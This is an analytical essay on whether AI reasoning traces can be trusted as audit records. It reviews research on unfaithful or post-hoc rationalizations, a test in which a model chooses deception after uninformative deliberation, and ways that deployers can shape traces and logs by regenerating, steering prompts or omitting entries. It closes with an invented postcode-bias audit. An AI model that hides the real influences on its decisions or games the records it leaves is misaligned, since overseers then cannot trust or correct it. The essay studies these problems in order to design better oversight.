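Some of the paper's figures also contradict each other. It measures the distance between the models' distribution of stages and people's with Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and, on the usual scale, 1 for distributions with no overlap. One caption gives a range of about 0.20 to 0.76 across models, but another puts every model above 0.60, with a mean of 0.71. The main table puts 14% of answers below Stage 5, but the charts for individual models show almost none there. The models use more high-stage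 language than the human baseline in all of these figures, so the broad finding holds, but the exact size of the gap is unclear.

The comparison between reasons and choices is more relevant to an audit. Overall, the stage of a model's reasoning was associated with the action it chose, with a Cramér's V of 0.61, where 0 means no association and 1 a perfect one. Most models' reasons broadly fitted their choices. But a model that chose first and then wrote suitable reasons could produce the same figure, so a high V isn't evidence of faithfulness.

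The fit between stated reasons and choices was worst in GPT-OSS-120B, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-80B. These models gave high-stage principles for choices that the researchers considered lower-stage, which the paper calls "moral decoupling". The charts class each choice as breaking or following a rule and treat breaking it as the principled option. That is doubtful, because Kohlberg classified people by their reasons, and someone at any stage could argue for or against stealing. A model that keeps a promise because everyone deserves to be able to trust others isn't contradicting itself. Some of the apparent mismatch may therefore come from how the researchers classified the choices.

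Models almost always broke the rule in the trolley, stolen-food and promise dilemmas, but almost always followed it in the dilemma about a doctor telling the truth. Their style of reasoning hardly changed across these dilemmas, so an appeal to dignity or universal principles is little help in predicting what a model will decide.

### The same story, told differently

An auditor without an answer key can still check whether a model treats like cases alike. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) measured this in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, using 2,939 stories from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. Four models from 2024 and 2025 assigned the blame, then did so again after changes to the story or the prompt.

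| What changed | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|
| Nothing (the same story, run three times) | 4% to 13%, depending on the model |
| A trivial detail, such as a remark about the weather | 7.5% |
| An added sentence meant to shift the blame | 10.8% |
| The same instructions, moved to the system message | 22.5% |
| The explanation requested before the verdict | 22.8% |
| The point of view of the story | 24.3% |

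Trivial edits had little effect on the models' answers, since a 7.5% rate of change is within the range of their usual variation between runs. Changing the point of view had a real effect, but the narrator may not be the only cause. The retold stories also dropped the forum's own terms and used different instructions, which the experiment shows can matter a lot.

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that prompt design matters more than anything else they tested. But they measured the rates for the two prompt changes on 100 stories chosen to include equal numbers of four verdicts. In the full set, more than half of the verdicts blamed the other person, and those were by far the most stable. The smaller set therefore has a larger share of borderline cases, which would raise its rates. Prompt design clearly matters, but its lead over the other changes is uncertain.

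These results are a problem for the city because the style of the forms could affect the ranking if A describes the situation in the first person and a social worker describes B's in the third. The supplier's decision to ask for the four steps before the judgment could also affect it. In either case, the model would still produce a presentable argument. Zhu and Lazar cite another study in which irrelevant emotional context shifted models' moral judgments by more than 30%, even in cases with little ambiguity.

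An explanation may reveal little about such a change, as one of the Reddit stories shows. A man questioned his girlfriend's decision to drink caffeinated tea, because caffeine gives her severe anxiety. Three of the four models said that nobody was at fault. When the researchers replaced his closing question with "I don't think I did anything wrong here", three of the four blamed him. Claude 3.7 Sonnet called him "paternalistic", and DeepSeek V3 said that he had failed to respect her autonomy. Both criticisms are reasonable, but the behaviour they describe was in both versions of the story. None of the reasons quoted in the paper mentions the sentence that changed.

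This is one story, and a borderline one, so chance may have played a part. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva nevertheless conclude that models' explanations in general are "verdict-conditioned rationalizations". In their standard prompt the verdict comes first, so the explanation couldn't have caused it. Their broader evidence is that the tone and vocabulary of explanations shift when the prompt or the story changes. This evidence is weaker, because a faithful explanation would also change when the verdict did.

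Longer deliberation didn't solve the problem. Four models that reason before answering, including DeepSeek R1 and Claude with extended thinking, still changed 19.4% of their verdicts. Verdicts agreed only 37.9% of the time when the traces showed signs of checking, such as reconsidering a first impression, under all three versions of the prompt, compared with 76.2% when they never did.

Checking probably didn't cause the disagreement. When one model checked itself on a story, the others did too 85% of the time, which suggests that they were responding to a hard case. An auditor can treat a trace full of second thoughts as a sign that the verdict might have gone the other way, but not as a sign of extra care that makes the verdict more trustworthy.

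### Can a reader predict the choice from the trace?

None of the studies above tests faithfulness directly. A direct test would be a hint test with moral cases instead of exam questions. *Think Before You Lie* (Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2026) came closer by examining whether the reasons in a trace point to the choice that follows.

Researchers gave models dilemmas in which honesty has a downside. In one, a manager praises you for a teammate's analysis, and correcting the mistake will cost you a raise of between $1,000 and $100,000. The model deliberates and then recommends the honest or the deceptive option. The researchers took traces from Gemma 3 27B, half leading to each option, and cut each one off before it revealed the decision. They then asked Gemini 3 Flash to predict the choice from the remaining deliberation, which averaged nearly 1,000 words.

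It was right about 97% of the time when the choice was honest and 53% of the time when it was deceptive. For 100 traces of each kind, that gives:

| Gemma's actual choice | Gemini predicted honesty | Gemini predicted deception |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | 97 | 3 |
| Deceptive | 47 | 53 |

Yuan and colleagues describe the second figure as no better than chance, which understates how informative the traces are. Predictions of deception were correct in 53 of 56 cases (95%), but predictions of honesty were correct in only 97 of 144 (67%). A trace that leans towards deception is therefore a good warning, while one that looks honest offers limited reassurance. In practice the models chose honesty more often than not, so predictions of honesty would be correct more than 67% of the time and predictions of deception somewhat less than 95%.

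The failures are the most relevant results for someone in A's position. Gemma was over 90% confident in its choices, yet nearly half of the deceptive ones followed traces that didn't give the second model a sufficient clue to the choice. Many traces read like balanced lists of pros and cons, and something not revealed in the text then determined the decision. The city's trace is similar. Its third step lists A's wait and the children's safety as opposing considerations, and which one counts for more is stated only in the fourth.

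The cut removed about 240 words from the average trace, and some of the failures may have occurred simply because those words included the decisive argument. Prediction is also an imperfect measure of faithfulness. If A's postcode had led the city's model to write about B's children, a reader could predict the ranking without learning that the postcode caused it.

Models chose the honest answer more often when they reasoned first, and honesty generally increased with the length of the reasoning. Yuan and colleagues doubt that the arguments themselves fully explain this. They found that rewording the dilemma, running it again or adding random noise to the activations flipped deceptive answers much more often than honest ones. On their account, writing a long passage disturbs the model's state in a similar way, and the model tends to end up at the honest answer because that answer is more stable.

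If that is correct, a trace can change a model's decision without its arguments causing the change. The evidence is indirect. A stronger test would replace the arguments with unrelated text of the same length and see whether honesty still increased. Still, this possibility means that faithfulness can't be established just by showing that the city's ranking changes when the model skips the four steps, because the steps could affect the result even if the sentence about the children does not.

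## Can a company shape the trace, and would an auditor notice?

A company can shape what an auditor reads without altering any entries, because it chooses the prompt, the attempt it keeps, the version of the text and the cases that go into the file. The auditor would often have no way to tell from the file alone. If the company uses a closed commercial model, it can't save the raw trace. Careful reading is not much of a safeguard, because language models struggle to pick out which steps of a trace mattered, and people rely more on an answer that comes with an explanation, whether or not the answer is right.

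### Misleading without altering anything

Researchers who test traces publish the embarrassing ones along with the rest, but a supplier that expects an inspector to read its traces has a reason to keep embarrassing material out of them. The easiest place to start is the prompt. If the city's prompt asks the model to explain the ranking in terms of each household's needs, the model will write about needs. If it asks for every detail on the forms that could have affected the ranking, the model might mention the postcode. Both texts would be genuine output. In the humanities grants case, the prompt was more revealing than ChatGPT's answers, so an inspector who receives only the answers may miss the best evidence.

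The company can also ask again. A model's text varies between runs, and nothing obliges anyone to keep the first attempt. If each attempt mentions an awkward factor with probability $m$, independently of the others, then

$$\text{chance that at least one of } k \text{ attempts omits it} = 1 - m^k$$

With $m = 0.7$, close to the average disclosure rate in Young's hint tests, one attempt omits the factor 30% of the time. Five attempts produce at least one trace that omits it 83% of the time, and ten attempts do so 97% of the time. The company could then file that trace exactly as the model wrote it. This could happen without any intent to deceive, because software commonly retries when output fails a check, and a supplier might add a check that rejects any trace containing an address to protect privacy.

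Keeping a shorter text has a similar effect. Young searched thinking texts and answers separately and found that, in more than half of the cases where a model followed a hint, words related to the hint appeared only in the thinking text. A company that deleted the thinking text to save storage or hold less personal data would lose those mentions.

Finally, the company may choose which cases to hand over. Suppose the city has 10,000 traces and 100 of them contain something improper. If the city picks 50 for the inspector, it can leave out all 100 improper ones. A random sample of 50 would include at least one of them about 40% of the time.

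| What the company does | What could expose it |
|---|---|
| Words the prompt to steer the rationale | The prompt and its earlier versions |
| Regenerates until a trace reads well | A count of model runs from a source the company doesn't control |
| Keeps a summary or only the answer | The raw trace, if anyone still has it |
| Leaves out cases | A separate list of everyone who applied |

Developers can go further, because training a model to write acceptable-looking traces can separate what it writes from how it behaves.

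### Explanations between opponents

This problem is older than reasoning traces. A conventional credit model gives no reasons, so companies run a second program to explain its decisions afterwards. Some of these programs, such as SHAP and LIME, estimate how much each fact about the applicant contributed. Others give a counterfactual explanation, which describes a change that would have reversed the decision, such as "you would have got the loan with a higher income".

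In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) argue that such programs are useful only when both sides want the same thing, as when engineers debug their own model. A bank that refuses a loan, however, knows that the customer may use the explanation against it, so it has no incentive to reveal a weakness.

The bank can also choose among many explanations. Bordt and colleagues ran four explanation methods on the same person and the same model and got markedly different answers about which facts mattered. On a German credit dataset, they found more than 100 counterfactual explanations for each person. A bank could therefore truthfully tell an applicant that a higher income would have changed the result, and leave out that a different address would have changed it too. Choosing a different model gives the bank still more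 options. Fewer than half of the counterfactual explanations that worked for one model also worked for a second model that had reached the same decision about the same person. Each choice is defensible by itself, so an outsider has little to object to.

Fairwashing means using explanations to make an unfair model look fair. In *Fairwashing*, Aïvodji and colleagues (2019) built software to search for simple rules that closely match an unfair model's decisions but look considerably fairer than the model.

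A hypothetical lender's model decides 1,000 applications. It refuses 250 people because their incomes are low and another 50, whose incomes are fine, because they moved recently. The lender tells its regulator that the model refuses people with low incomes. That rule matches 950 of the 1,000 decisions, so the lender can advertise its explanation as 95% accurate. The other 50 decisions are the refusals for moving recently, which a regulator would want to know about.

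Bordt and colleagues conclude that an examiner who can query a system should ignore the company's explanations and test the system directly. This is good advice for A's postcode. They also argue that a complicated model has no unique true reason for a decision, which seems right if it means that no single method correctly divides the credit among the inputs. But some questions about a model have definite answers, such as whether A would usually have ranked first with a different postcode. A company that answers such a question wrongly can't blame the choice of method.

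Explanations are still useful when someone else can query the system, because a refused applicant can't query it and needs a stated reason to argue with. But the applicant is badly placed to get an honest one. Bordt and colleagues point out that an explainer has more reason to tell the truth when it will deal with the same listener again. A bank meets its regulator every year but may never see a refused applicant again.

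The paper is about explanations that a separate program produces after the decision. But the company has at least as much freedom to shape a trace, since it can rewrite the prompt in ordinary English and run it again for a few cents.

### What can customers of closed models keep?

A lender that rents a model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google can't save the raw trace, and it may not realise this until someone asks for it. McCanna's blog post *The text in Claude Code’s “Extended Thinking” output is not authentic* describes opening the session logs that Anthropic's coding tool had saved to disk, expecting to read the model's reasoning, and finding an encrypted string of about 600 characters instead of text.

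The providers' documentation sets out what customers can keep instead. The OpenAI entries come from OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, which covers models up to GPT-5.5.

| Provider | Readable text | Raw trace | What else the customer can save |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | A summary, on request | No | The number of reasoning tokens; an encrypted copy, on request |
| Anthropic | A summary, off by default on newer models | No | An encrypted copy |
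| Google | A summary, which may be empty | No | The number of thinking tokens; an encrypted representation |

Much of the text a model produces can be missing from the customer's file. In one of OpenAI's examples, 1,024 of the model's 1,186 output tokens, about 86%, were reasoning. An auditor can use the count to judge how much reasoning there was, but not what it contained.

A lender might try to get around this by telling the model to write out its reasoning in the answer. Anthropic warns that several of its newer models may refuse such a request, and that the refusal will be labeled "reasoning_extraction". The lender can still ask the model to justify its decision, but the answer would be a rationale rather than a trace.

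A deployer can also easily misdescribe the reasoning records it keeps. Google's cloud documentation describes what Agent Studio shows users as the "full thinking process" in one place and a "summarized thought process" in another. A deployer that reads only the first phrase might tell a regulator in good faith that it has kept the model's full reasoning.

The provider may not keep the original for long either. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) promises eligible customers that OpenAI won't keep their prompts or the model's responses after it has processed a request. Anthropic instead introduced a 30-day retention policy for business customers using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two of its strongest models at the time, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). Many complaints arrive after those 30 days.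 The EU's six-month minimum for keeping logs wouldn't necessarily help, because it covers only logs that the supplier or deployer controls, and neither controls the raw trace.

The encrypted copy may not give an inspector access to the full text. The lender can store it for years, and Anthropic's servers decrypt it whenever a customer sends it back to continue a conversation, but decrypting an old file for an inspector is a different service. McCanna adds that customers can get the full text under an enterprise agreement. A deployer that expects to answer to a regulator should settle access in the contract, because it will have little leverage after a complaint.

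Without such a term, an honest lender can give the regulator its prompt, the model's answer and a summary, but it can't vouch for the summary because it has never seen the original trace. Some regulators can order a provider to produce more, if the provider still has it.

### A genuine log with missing entries

Auditors distinguish integrity, which means that nobody has changed a log's entries, from completeness, which means that every event has an entry. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) uses an invented firm to explain why signed logs prove only integrity, though companies often offer them as proof of both.

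The firm claims that a person approves every external email its AI agent sends. The agent's log has a digital signature, and each entry includes a code calculated from the entry before it, which makes later edits easier to detect. The log passes these checks and lists three emails with attachments. But the firm's mail gateway, a separate system that every outgoing email must pass through, recorded four from the agent's account. The agent's log can't show whether the agent sent the fourth outside its logged path, the log dropped an entry, or a person used the same account.

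Zhao proves the general point by comparing two possible histories. In one, the agent sends two emails, both with approval. In the other, it sends the same two and then a third without approval, which it never logs. The log is identical in both histories, so nobody can establish from it alone that every email had approval. Signatures don't change this, because they cover only the entries that exist. A single email is enough to disprove the claim, provided that the list of approvals is complete and the email isn't on it.

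The proof assumes that the second record is accurate and outside the firm's control, but a real gateway may not always meet those conditions. Still, one experiment suggests that a second record helps a great deal in practice. Zhao cites a preprint by Dai and colleagues (2026), who planted 28 omissions and fabrications in the log that an agent's own software kept. A chain of codes over that log revealed none of them, while a log kept outside the software revealed all 28.

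The same gap exists in the housing case. If the city compared A and B six times and logged only the sixth, its log would pass every integrity check. The application register, which lists everyone who applied, could reveal a missing applicant but not the five missing comparisons. The gap is a little smaller for a customer of a closed model, because the provider's bill is a record that the customer doesn't write. An auditor could compare the usage on the bill with the entries in the log. Extra runs may have innocent causes, such as a dropped connection, but the customer would have to explain them.

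### How record-keeping changes what people write

The people around the model also write records, and they know who will read them. For *Accountability Capture* (2025), Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues surveyed 100 professionals in 21 countries who build, manage or use algorithmic systems. Fifty-eight said record-keeping had changed their organisation, and 50 of those called the changes positive. One said employees "became more serious about the need for documenting what is relevant".

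But 23 of the 100 said that employees had tried to push back against record-keeping or evade it. In one account, people made "mass changes to information" to meet their performance targets and reversed the changes after the audit. Chappidi and colleagues also list subtler methods, such as adjusting when they record an entry, putting an event in a flattering category or avoiding work that leaves a record. They say people may do these things, but didn't count how many respondents had seen each one.

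The survey is a rough guide. Its participants came from an online recruitment platform and described their own experience, which for most was five years or less. They could report only the evasion they had noticed, so the true figure may be higher. The survey also covered record-keeping in general, not reasoning traces.

The same thing could happen in the housing office. If the city makes officers write a paragraph whenever they change the model's ranking, but lets them accept it with one click, some will accept rankings they doubt. Others will paste step 4 into the box instead of writing their own reasons. The log of overrides would otherwise be good evidence of human oversight, but it would then mostly reflect officers' reluctance to do the extra writing.

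### Which steps mattered?

Suppose that an auditor does obtain a complete set of raw traces. The next difficulty is to work out which sentences affected the answer. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* measures this by interrupting the model after each step and letting it finish 50 times. The importance of a step is then the change it makes to the chance of reaching the original answer:

$$\text{importance} = P(\text{same answer} \mid \text{text including the step}) - P(\text{same answer} \mid \text{text before the step})$$

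In one trace about a geometry problem, the model twice wrote that it might have made an error, and a reader would have had little reason to treat the two sentences differently. The first, about the problem's setup, changed nothing, but the second, about the position of a point, raised the chance that the model would give its final answer from about 52% to 94%.

*Legibility is Not Interpretability* then tested whether language models could find the important steps from the text alone. They did better than chance, but even the best scored only about a ninth of the maximum that measurement noise allowed. Extra training helped, though mainly with traces that ended in a wrong answer. Of the 0.5% of steps that the trained models rated most important, 55% to 60% were actually important in traces with wrong answers, compared with 8% to 16% in traces with right answers. For a moral question like the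 housing case, an auditor usually doesn't know whether the answer is right.

The judges in this test were language models, and the traces came from small models doing mathematics. A human auditor might do better, or might be more easily impressed. The study's test with hints did use moral material, 100 anecdotes whose authors most readers thought were in the wrong. The share of traces with at least one important step was 58% without a hint, but only 15% with a hint that the author was not in the wrong.

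Software that checks whether a form is complete won't detect that a company has shaped the trace. In *Record Sufficiency* (Brandes, 2026), an independent researcher took three invented decision records and made 164 faulty versions, each with one defect. A standard format check rejected every version that lacked a required field and accepted all the others. It also accepted a record in which the claim, the rule and the route for a challenge were blank. Brandes designed further checks for other defects, but concedes that a false record passes all of them.

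### Do explanations make people trust wrong answers?

There is fairly good evidence that people rely more on a language model's answer when it comes with an explanation, whether or not the answer is correct. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) reports this effect in a preregistered experiment in which 308 people answered factual questions with a model's help. Participants relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contained inconsistencies or when the answer came with sources.

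Those participants were not housing officers, and a factual question has an answer that someone can look up. A trained officer with both files on the desk might be harder to sway, but would have no reference book to show that B shouldn't have come first. The finding about inconsistencies is a problem for auditors, because a company that regenerates a trace until it reads well removes the flaws that make readers cautious.

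*The Case Against Explainability* (Wasserman Rozen, Elkin-Koren and Gilad-Bachrach, 2023) identifies four purposes of giving reasons in law: better decisions, due process, respect for the people involved, and the authority of whoever decides. The first depends on a human decision-maker, who tends to think more carefully when they will have to explain the decision. The requirement doesn't have this effect on a model. The paper concludes that machine explanations fail at the first three purposes and do very well at the fourth. Such an explanation would make A more willing to accept the ranking without improving it, so a right to an explanation could in some cases do A more harm than good.

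That conclusion is a little too bleak, because the managers who buy and configure the tool might remove the postcode from the form if they knew they would have to explain its use to applicants. But this works only if the explanation has to be true. If a fluent paragraph about children is enough, the managers can keep the postcode on the form.

### People manage paper files too

A defender of traces could fairly reply that officials have always written memos with a judge in mind, as in the census case. An auditor who rejects traces because companies can shape them would have to reject most human records too.

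This is true, but managing a human file takes more effort and leaves more evidence. An official who wants a better reason has to think of one or ask colleagues, which may leave messages for a court to find. A company can generate ten traces in a minute and keep the best one, and the other nine are lost unless something recorded them.

One advantage of traces over paper is that software can search all of them. Instead of relying on a sample of 50, an auditor could search the city's 10,000 traces for every one that mentions ethnicity or gets an applicant's age wrong. The auditor could also compare the model's reasoning about different groups. If a long wait is treated as a strong claim in 60% of traces from one district and 20% of traces from similar cases in another, the auditor has good reason to test the model, even without believing that any trace is faithful. Hardly any housing office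 could produce handwritten notes consistent enough for that comparison.

The company can run the same search first and learn which traces to regenerate or leave out. The auditor should therefore check the number of traces against the bill or the application register before searching them.

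## What would a usable record contain, and how could it be tested?

A usable record would let someone outside the city repeat the model's comparison of A and B, see who made the final decision and under which rule, and challenge that decision. It would include the reasoning trace, labelled as text the model wrote and not as the explanation of its ranking. Researchers have proposed several formats that come close to meeting these requirements. But nobody can tell from a record alone whether it is true, so an auditor also has to rerun the model on altered files. In the invented audit below, changing an old postcode alters the result much more often than chance would, and the postcode is missing from 57 of the 60 traces involved.

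### Four designs

Cobbe and colleagues propose the broadest design, which they call reviewability. They divide the life of a decision system into commissioning, model building, decision-making and investigation, and ask at each stage who may later have to answer to whom. For the housing tool, the file would cover why the city wanted it, what the city can demand from the supplier under the contract, who left the postcode in the form, and what the officer saw on screen. They insist on recording what actually happens, because daily practice often departs from the manual. But they don't prescribe a format, so two cities could follow the approach and produce files that a regulator couldn't compare.

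Ojewale and colleagues focus on the system's history. Software adds an entry whenever someone trains, tests, deploys or reconfigures the model, and people add their approvals and waivers (permissions to skip a normal control). Each entry gives the time, the person or program that acted, and identifiers for the model, dataset and deployment. Ojewale and colleagues acknowledge that this trail shows the order of events but not whether one caused another.

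They also link the entries so that later edits become visible. A hash function turns text of any length into a short code, and even a small change to the text gives a different code. If $e_i$ is entry number $i$ and $H$ is the hash function, the code stored with that entry is

$$h_i = H(e_i,\, h_{i-1})$$

Each code depends on the one before it, so someone who alters entry 40 has to recalculate its code and every later one, or the codes won't match.

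But whoever controls the whole log can do that recalculation. They can also delete the last 20 entries, and the remaining chain will still pass. Ojewale and colleagues write that replaying the chain would confirm that nobody truncated the log, but this holds only if someone else has a copy of a recent code. Zhao calls such a copy a checkpoint. The city could create one by emailing the latest code to its external auditor every night.

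Chang and Chang (2026), in *TRACE*, propose a format for recording the reasoning itself, with fields for the claim, the evidence, the objections, the checks that failed, the missing evidence and a verdict. Such a record must exist before an AI system stores a memory or carries out a plan, and corrections appear as new versions beside the old ones. The verdict covers only how well supported a claim is, and the decision whether to act on it is made under a separate policy.

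This would improve on the city's four free-form steps. A record might list A's health as missing evidence and give "defer" as its verdict, so the officer would know what to find out. But a language model may fill in the fields, and Chang and Chang argue that language models produce plausible text without certifying the reasoning behind it. They answer that other software can at least check the fields. Software can compare A's eleven weeks of waiting with the form, but this doesn't help with the postcode, because the model would never list it as a premise. Chang and Chang have not yet tested whether their format improves decisions.

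Brandes proposes a record of one decision, written when someone settles a question that was open to dispute.

| Design | What it records | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewability | The whole process, from purchase to complaint | A fixed format |
| Audit trail | Changes to the system, and who approved them | Why a particular case came out as it did |
| TRACE | One piece of reasoning, with evidence and objections | Who had authority, how long the result lasts, how to challenge it |
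| Decision record | One decision, its rule, its limits and the route of challenge | Any proof that its contents are true |

The city could combine them, using Cobbe and colleagues' stages to decide where to look, an audit trail for the model's history, and a decision record for the choice between A and B.

### Log the reasoning, or ask for a justification?

AI companies, government institutes and academics who met in Singapore in May 2026 drew up practices for AI agents, which are models that take actions by themselves. Under these practices, developers should log reasoning traces as well as inputs, outputs, outcomes, and the tools an agent used and their settings. The traces should cover rejected plans and how retrieved information influenced the agent's decisions.

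The same guidance states elsewhere that traces are not always faithful, so a developer who follows it should not present the logged text as proof of that influence.

In *From "Thinking" to "Justifying"*, Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026) propose replacing the trace with something like a legal memo, in which the model states its conclusion first, then gives the evidence and defends the result. They tested four small open-weight models on yes-or-no questions from law, medicine and finance. Accuracy averaged 83.9% with this format, 78.6% when the models reasoned step by step first, and 80.9% when they gave no explanation.

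Part of that gain may come from answers being easier for software to find. When the researchers removed their instructions about presentation, accuracy on one financial task fell to 35%, worse than tossing a coin. The scoring software probably missed or misread many of those answers. Qian and colleagues measure faithfulness by checking for things like numbers, technical terms and phrases such as "based on". A false justification can score well on all of these measures, and they warn that a tidy structure may make wrong answers more convincing.

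This proposal is attractive for an audit because a justification written after the conclusion isn't presented as a record of how the model got there, so the officer can judge it simply as an argument. However, steps written after the conclusion can't contribute to the answer. The city could sensibly use a trace for eligibility, where the model may need those steps, and a justification for the choice between A and B, provided it labels each correctly.

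### Ten questions for a decision record

Brandes starts from four things a later reader may want to do: explain the decision, see how far anyone may rely on it, work through it again, and challenge it. Brandes includes a question if leaving it unanswered would make at least one of these impossible.

1. What did someone claim, and who claimed it?
2. Why was the matter not already settled?
3. What material did the decision rest on?
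4. Who or what decided?
5. Which rule applied, and how?
6. What was the result, where does it apply and for how long?
7. What does the result not establish?
8. What must remain true for the result to stand?
9. Can someone repeat the decision, and which parts can't they repeat?
10. On what grounds can someone challenge it, and where?

The seventh question is easy to overlook. If B gets the place, other staff may later conclude from the file that A's need was judged to be low. A note that the decision establishes nothing about A's claim to the next vacancy would prevent that.

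Brandes also separates four properties that people tend to run together.

| Property | What it means | Who can establish it |
|---|---|---|
| Conformance | The record has the right fields, none is blank, and they agree with each other | Software |
| Adequacy | The answers are specific enough to use | A reader |
| Fidelity | The record is a true account of the decision | Someone with evidence from outside the record |
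| Merits | The decision was right | A reviewer or a court |

Brandes calls a record "sufficient" if it is adequate and true. A record can be sufficient even if the decision was wrong, since a good record allows someone to find the mistake.

Fidelity is different from the faithfulness of a trace. The city's record can be true even if the trace is unfaithful, as long as the record labels the four steps as the model's output and not as the reasons for the ranking.

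### What software can check

The table below sorts Brandes's 164 faulty records by defect and shows what the basic format check and three further checks caught.

| Defect | Faulty records | Rejected by the format check | Caught by the further checks written for that defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| A required section is missing | 51 | 51 | None written for it |
| An answer is blank | 60 | 0 | 60 |
| A field needed for that type of decision is missing | 23 | 0 | 23 |
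| Two parts conflict, such as a rule that cites unlisted evidence | 30 | 0 | 30 |

Brandes chose the defects and wrote the checks, so the perfect score on the right is expected. This also means that 51 out of 164 is not an estimate of how many real defects a format check would find. Two other records are more informative because they pass every check.

One of the records is false. In the original case, three people labelled a product for a dataset and split two to one on whether it was a medical device. The false record changes the dissent to agreement and calls the decision unanimous. It differs from the true record in 15 values, passes all four checks and reads well. Someone could expose it only by looking at the labelling platform's own log.

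The other record accurately reports a mistaken decision. The rule flags changes to a medical trial's main outcome made after enrolment began, but the system flagged a change made before then. The record gives the rule and both dates, so a careful reader can apply the rule and get a different result, but software can't do this unless it can interpret the rule.

For the housing file, the city can therefore automate the search for blanks and contradictions, but a person has to read a sample. A claim that the officer "considered both applications" needs support from the case system, which logs whether anyone opened them.

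### A legal format with billions of entries

The EU already runs a public database of reasons for individual decisions. Under Article 17 of the Digital Services Act, the EU law on online services, a hosting company that restricts someone's content or account must send that person a statement of reasons. Online platforms also submit their statements to the database, which listed more than 4.7 billion in November 2026.

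Brandes compared the database's 35 fields with the ten questions. The fields fully cover four questions: what material the platform relied on, who decided, which rule applied, and what the restriction is. They partly cover two more, what was claimed and what the decision does not establish. They do not cover the other four: why the matter was unsettled, what must remain true, whether anyone can repeat the decision, and how to challenge it.

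The last gap affects only the public copy, which has no field for explaining how to seek redress. The law requires the statement sent to the user to include that explanation. The city will also have to choose what to leave out, because anything it publishes about A and B must contain far less than the letter to A.

Brandes then read 25 real entries from 25 platforms. The database has a dedicated field for why the content broke the rule, but in 18 of the 25 entries no free text explained this, and on a stricter reading 24 lacked an explanation. One platform had typed "VIDE", French for "empty", in the required field for the facts. Another admitted that it didn't know the date of the content and had copied the date of the decision to complete the upload. The sample is tiny, nearly all of it comes from one day, and a language model did the first coding, which Brandes then checked. Still, the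 examples show that platforms can fill in the fields required for an upload without providing the required information.

If a regulator required a "reasoning" field for AI decisions, the field would probably never contain "VIDE", because a language model would fill it with a relevant paragraph every time. The regulator would then lose the one visible sign that nobody had thought about the answer.

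### A record for A and B

The record below follows the ten questions and adds what an auditor would need to rerun the model. The third column names the writer of each item, as Zhao advises, because an inspector should trust an entry more if the people under inspection don't control it. All the details are invented.

| Item | Entry | Who or what writes it |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Which of two qualifying households gets the one free place? | Officer |
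| Inputs | Both application forms exactly as the model received them, including old postcodes | Case system |
| Model | Version, prompt, settings and time of the run | Model server |
| Model's recommendation | B above A | Model server |
| Reasoning trace | The four steps in full. *Text written by the model. Not verified as the cause of its recommendation.* | Model server |
| Rule applied | Emergency housing policy, version 3: health risk, waiting time, lack of alternatives | Officer |
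| Human decision | Officer opened both forms for nine minutes and chose B: "Two children under five would have nowhere to sleep on Friday." | Officer; times from the case system |
| Result | B has the place for 28 days | Officer |
| Limits | No finding about A's claim to the next place | Officer |
| Conditions | B's household still has nowhere else to go | Officer |
| Repeatable? | The model's comparison, yes. The officer's judgment, no | Officer |
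| Challenge | Review by a senior officer within 21 days, on the facts, the policy or the use of the tool | Officer |
| Test results | Latest audit of the tool, with date and model version | External auditor |

The trace takes up one of the thirteen rows. The officer's own sentence is in a separate row because the officer wrote it and can defend or withdraw it. If the officer had pasted step 4 into that row, a reviewer comparing the two rows would notice.

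The rows that record the exact inputs, model version, prompt and settings may be the most useful to a sceptical reader. Without them, nobody can repeat the comparison, and the trace becomes the only account of it.

### Changing the postcode in 400 files

Suppose an external auditor now examines the tool. Zhao recommends settling four things before anyone opens the records: the policy and its version, the cases and period covered, the records and their writers, and how to judge the evidence. The city claims that its tool ranks households only on the three factors in its policy. The auditor and the city agree that this claim fails if changing an old postcode alters recommendations clearly more often than rerunning the unchanged file does.

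The auditor then takes these steps:

1. Draw 400 past comparisons at random from the full log, after checking the log against the register of applications.
2. Rerun each comparison unchanged, using the saved model, prompt and settings.
3. Rerun it again, replacing the lower-ranked household's old postcode with one from another district.
4. Count how often each rerun gives a different recommendation from the one on file.
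5. For the comparisons that changed in step 3, read the original trace and note whether it mentions the postcode.

| What the auditor counted | Result | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendations that changed when nothing in the file did | 16 of 400 | 4% | 2% to 6% |
| Recommendations that changed with the postcode | 60 of 400 | 15% | 11.5% to 18.5% |
| Original traces that mention the postcode, among those 60 | 3 of 60 | 5% | 1% to 14% |

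The interval allows for luck in which files the auditor happened to draw. For a share $p$ in a sample of $n$ files, a common approximation is

$$p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = 0.15 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.15 \times 0.85}{400}} \approx 0.15 \pm 0.035$$

The third row needs a more exact method because the count is so small.

*Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) uses the same basic design to look for influences on a model's decisions that are missing from its trace. It changes a factor in the input to see whether the decision changes, then checks whether the trace mentions that factor.

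The unchanged reruns in step 2 keep the auditor from blaming the postcode for changes that would have happened anyway. They also help confirm that the city handed over the right model, because 96% of the model's recommendations match those on file. If only 70% had matched, the auditor should have stopped and asked what the city was really running.

### What the auditor may conclude

The postcode affects the tool's recommendations. Subtracting the 4% that changed by themselves leaves an effect of 11 percentage points (roughly 7 to 15). If the city made 10,000 such comparisons last year, the lower-ranked household would have come first with a different previous postcode in about 1,100 of them, give or take 400. The city's claim fails, since its policy doesn't mention previous addresses.

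The traces also rarely reveal this. About 44 of the 60 changes are probably due to the postcode, and even if all three mentions belong to those 44, the traces disclose only 7% of them. Before someone reads a trace from the archive, there is an 11% chance that a different postcode would have reversed the comparison. If they find no mention of a postcode, the chance is still just over 10%, assuming that traces mention postcodes only when they matter.

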